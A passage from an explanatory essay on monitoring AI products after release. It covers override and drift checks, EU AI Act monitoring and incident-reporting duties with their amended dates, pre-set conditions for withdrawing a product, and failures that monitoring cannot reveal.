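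A falling number of overrides can mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking it. To tell which, the company can sample cases in which the system was wrong and check how often people caught the error.

Automatic counts also don't depend on anyone remembering to file a report. For example, the captain of the Lion Air flight from Denpasar did not mention that his crew had used the cutout switches, but an automatic message could have alerted maintenance staff. Somebody would still have had to act on it overnight to prevent the next morning's crash.

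A *drift check* compares current behaviour with behaviour at the time of validation. Suppose operators answered 80% of alarms in the trial and the product now raises 1,000 alarms a week. If behaviour hasn't changed, the weekly response rate will usually be between about 76% and 84%, so a result outside that range is worth investigating. But if the true rate falls by half a percentage point each week, the weekly figure will take about eight weeks to leave the range. A running total of the weekly shortfalls from 80% would reveal the decline after about six.

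Drift does not always affect the decision. When Persson and colleagues compared early and late Upworthy tests, only about 18% of the data overlapped, and their worst-case formula allowed for a very large error. But the actual error in the estimated effect of question headlines was at most 0.013 percentage points, about a ninth of the effect. Much of the change was a shift in click rates that affected both headlines equally. A company should therefore monitor the quantity its decision depends on, as well as general changes in its data.

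### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires some of this monitoring for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after release according to a written plan, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

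The starting dates have changed. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

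This amendment postpones only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. The monitoring and reporting duties are in a later chapter, in Articles 72 and 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats them as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that the duties don't apply to it yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template.

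Many existing products may stay outside these rules for years. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Annex III rules will cover systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A company that validated its product only with simulated users and released it in November 2027 might never have to meet the high-risk requirements if it made no substantial modifications.

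Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance. The extent of this duty is uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

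A more basic problem is that incident reports can miss a wrong behaviour model until it leads to harm, because the Act defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, such as a death. If operators ignore 30 alarms and nothing happens, the company has no serious incident to report, even though the assumption that operators would respond has failed. Companies therefore need to include such near misses in their own monitoring plans.

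The same amendment lets providers of high-risk AI in many regulated products test it with people in real-world conditions before release, subject to safeguards. The Act had previously allowed such trials only for the uses listed in Annex III.

### Conditions for withdrawal

A company should decide before release what would make it withdraw a product, because by the time bad results arrive it will have customers, revenue and a public commitment to defend. It should set a measurable limit, name a person who can act on it, and keep a working alternative for users. A chatbot's developer can restore the previous version within a day or so, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in April 2025, but a hospital can't go back to alarms it has removed, so it should keep the old ones until it has evidence that the new ones work.

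Strict limits also produce false alarms. If a weekly check has a 2.5% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, it has a 73% chance of failing at least once in a year. A company that withdrew its product each time would soon stop trusting the check. It could instead pause the rollout after one failed check and withdraw the product if a second confirms the problem. If a failure could kill people, a single case may be enough to justify withdrawing the product.

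Regulators can force a withdrawal if the company does not act. Under the European Union's amended rules, the AI Office can order the withdrawal or recall of systems it supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Somebody must still notice the problem before the office can act.

### Failures that only an accident would reveal

Some wrong predictions would pass every check described here. The logs contain no record of how people respond to an emergency that has not happened since release. A power station can count ignored alarms every week without learning what its operators would do if 200 alarms sounded during a cyberattack. Drills help, but operators usually know a drill is not real.

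Monitoring can't show how users would respond to a warning that a company left out because simulated users never needed it. A fault that several organisations share can also stay hidden, because each one's records look normal until a common trigger affects them all.

Crisis forecasts are even harder to check. A government that holds back because a simulated opponent retaliated never learns whether the real one would have. If it attacks because the simulated opponent backed down, it will find out whether the forecast was right, but too late to change the decision.
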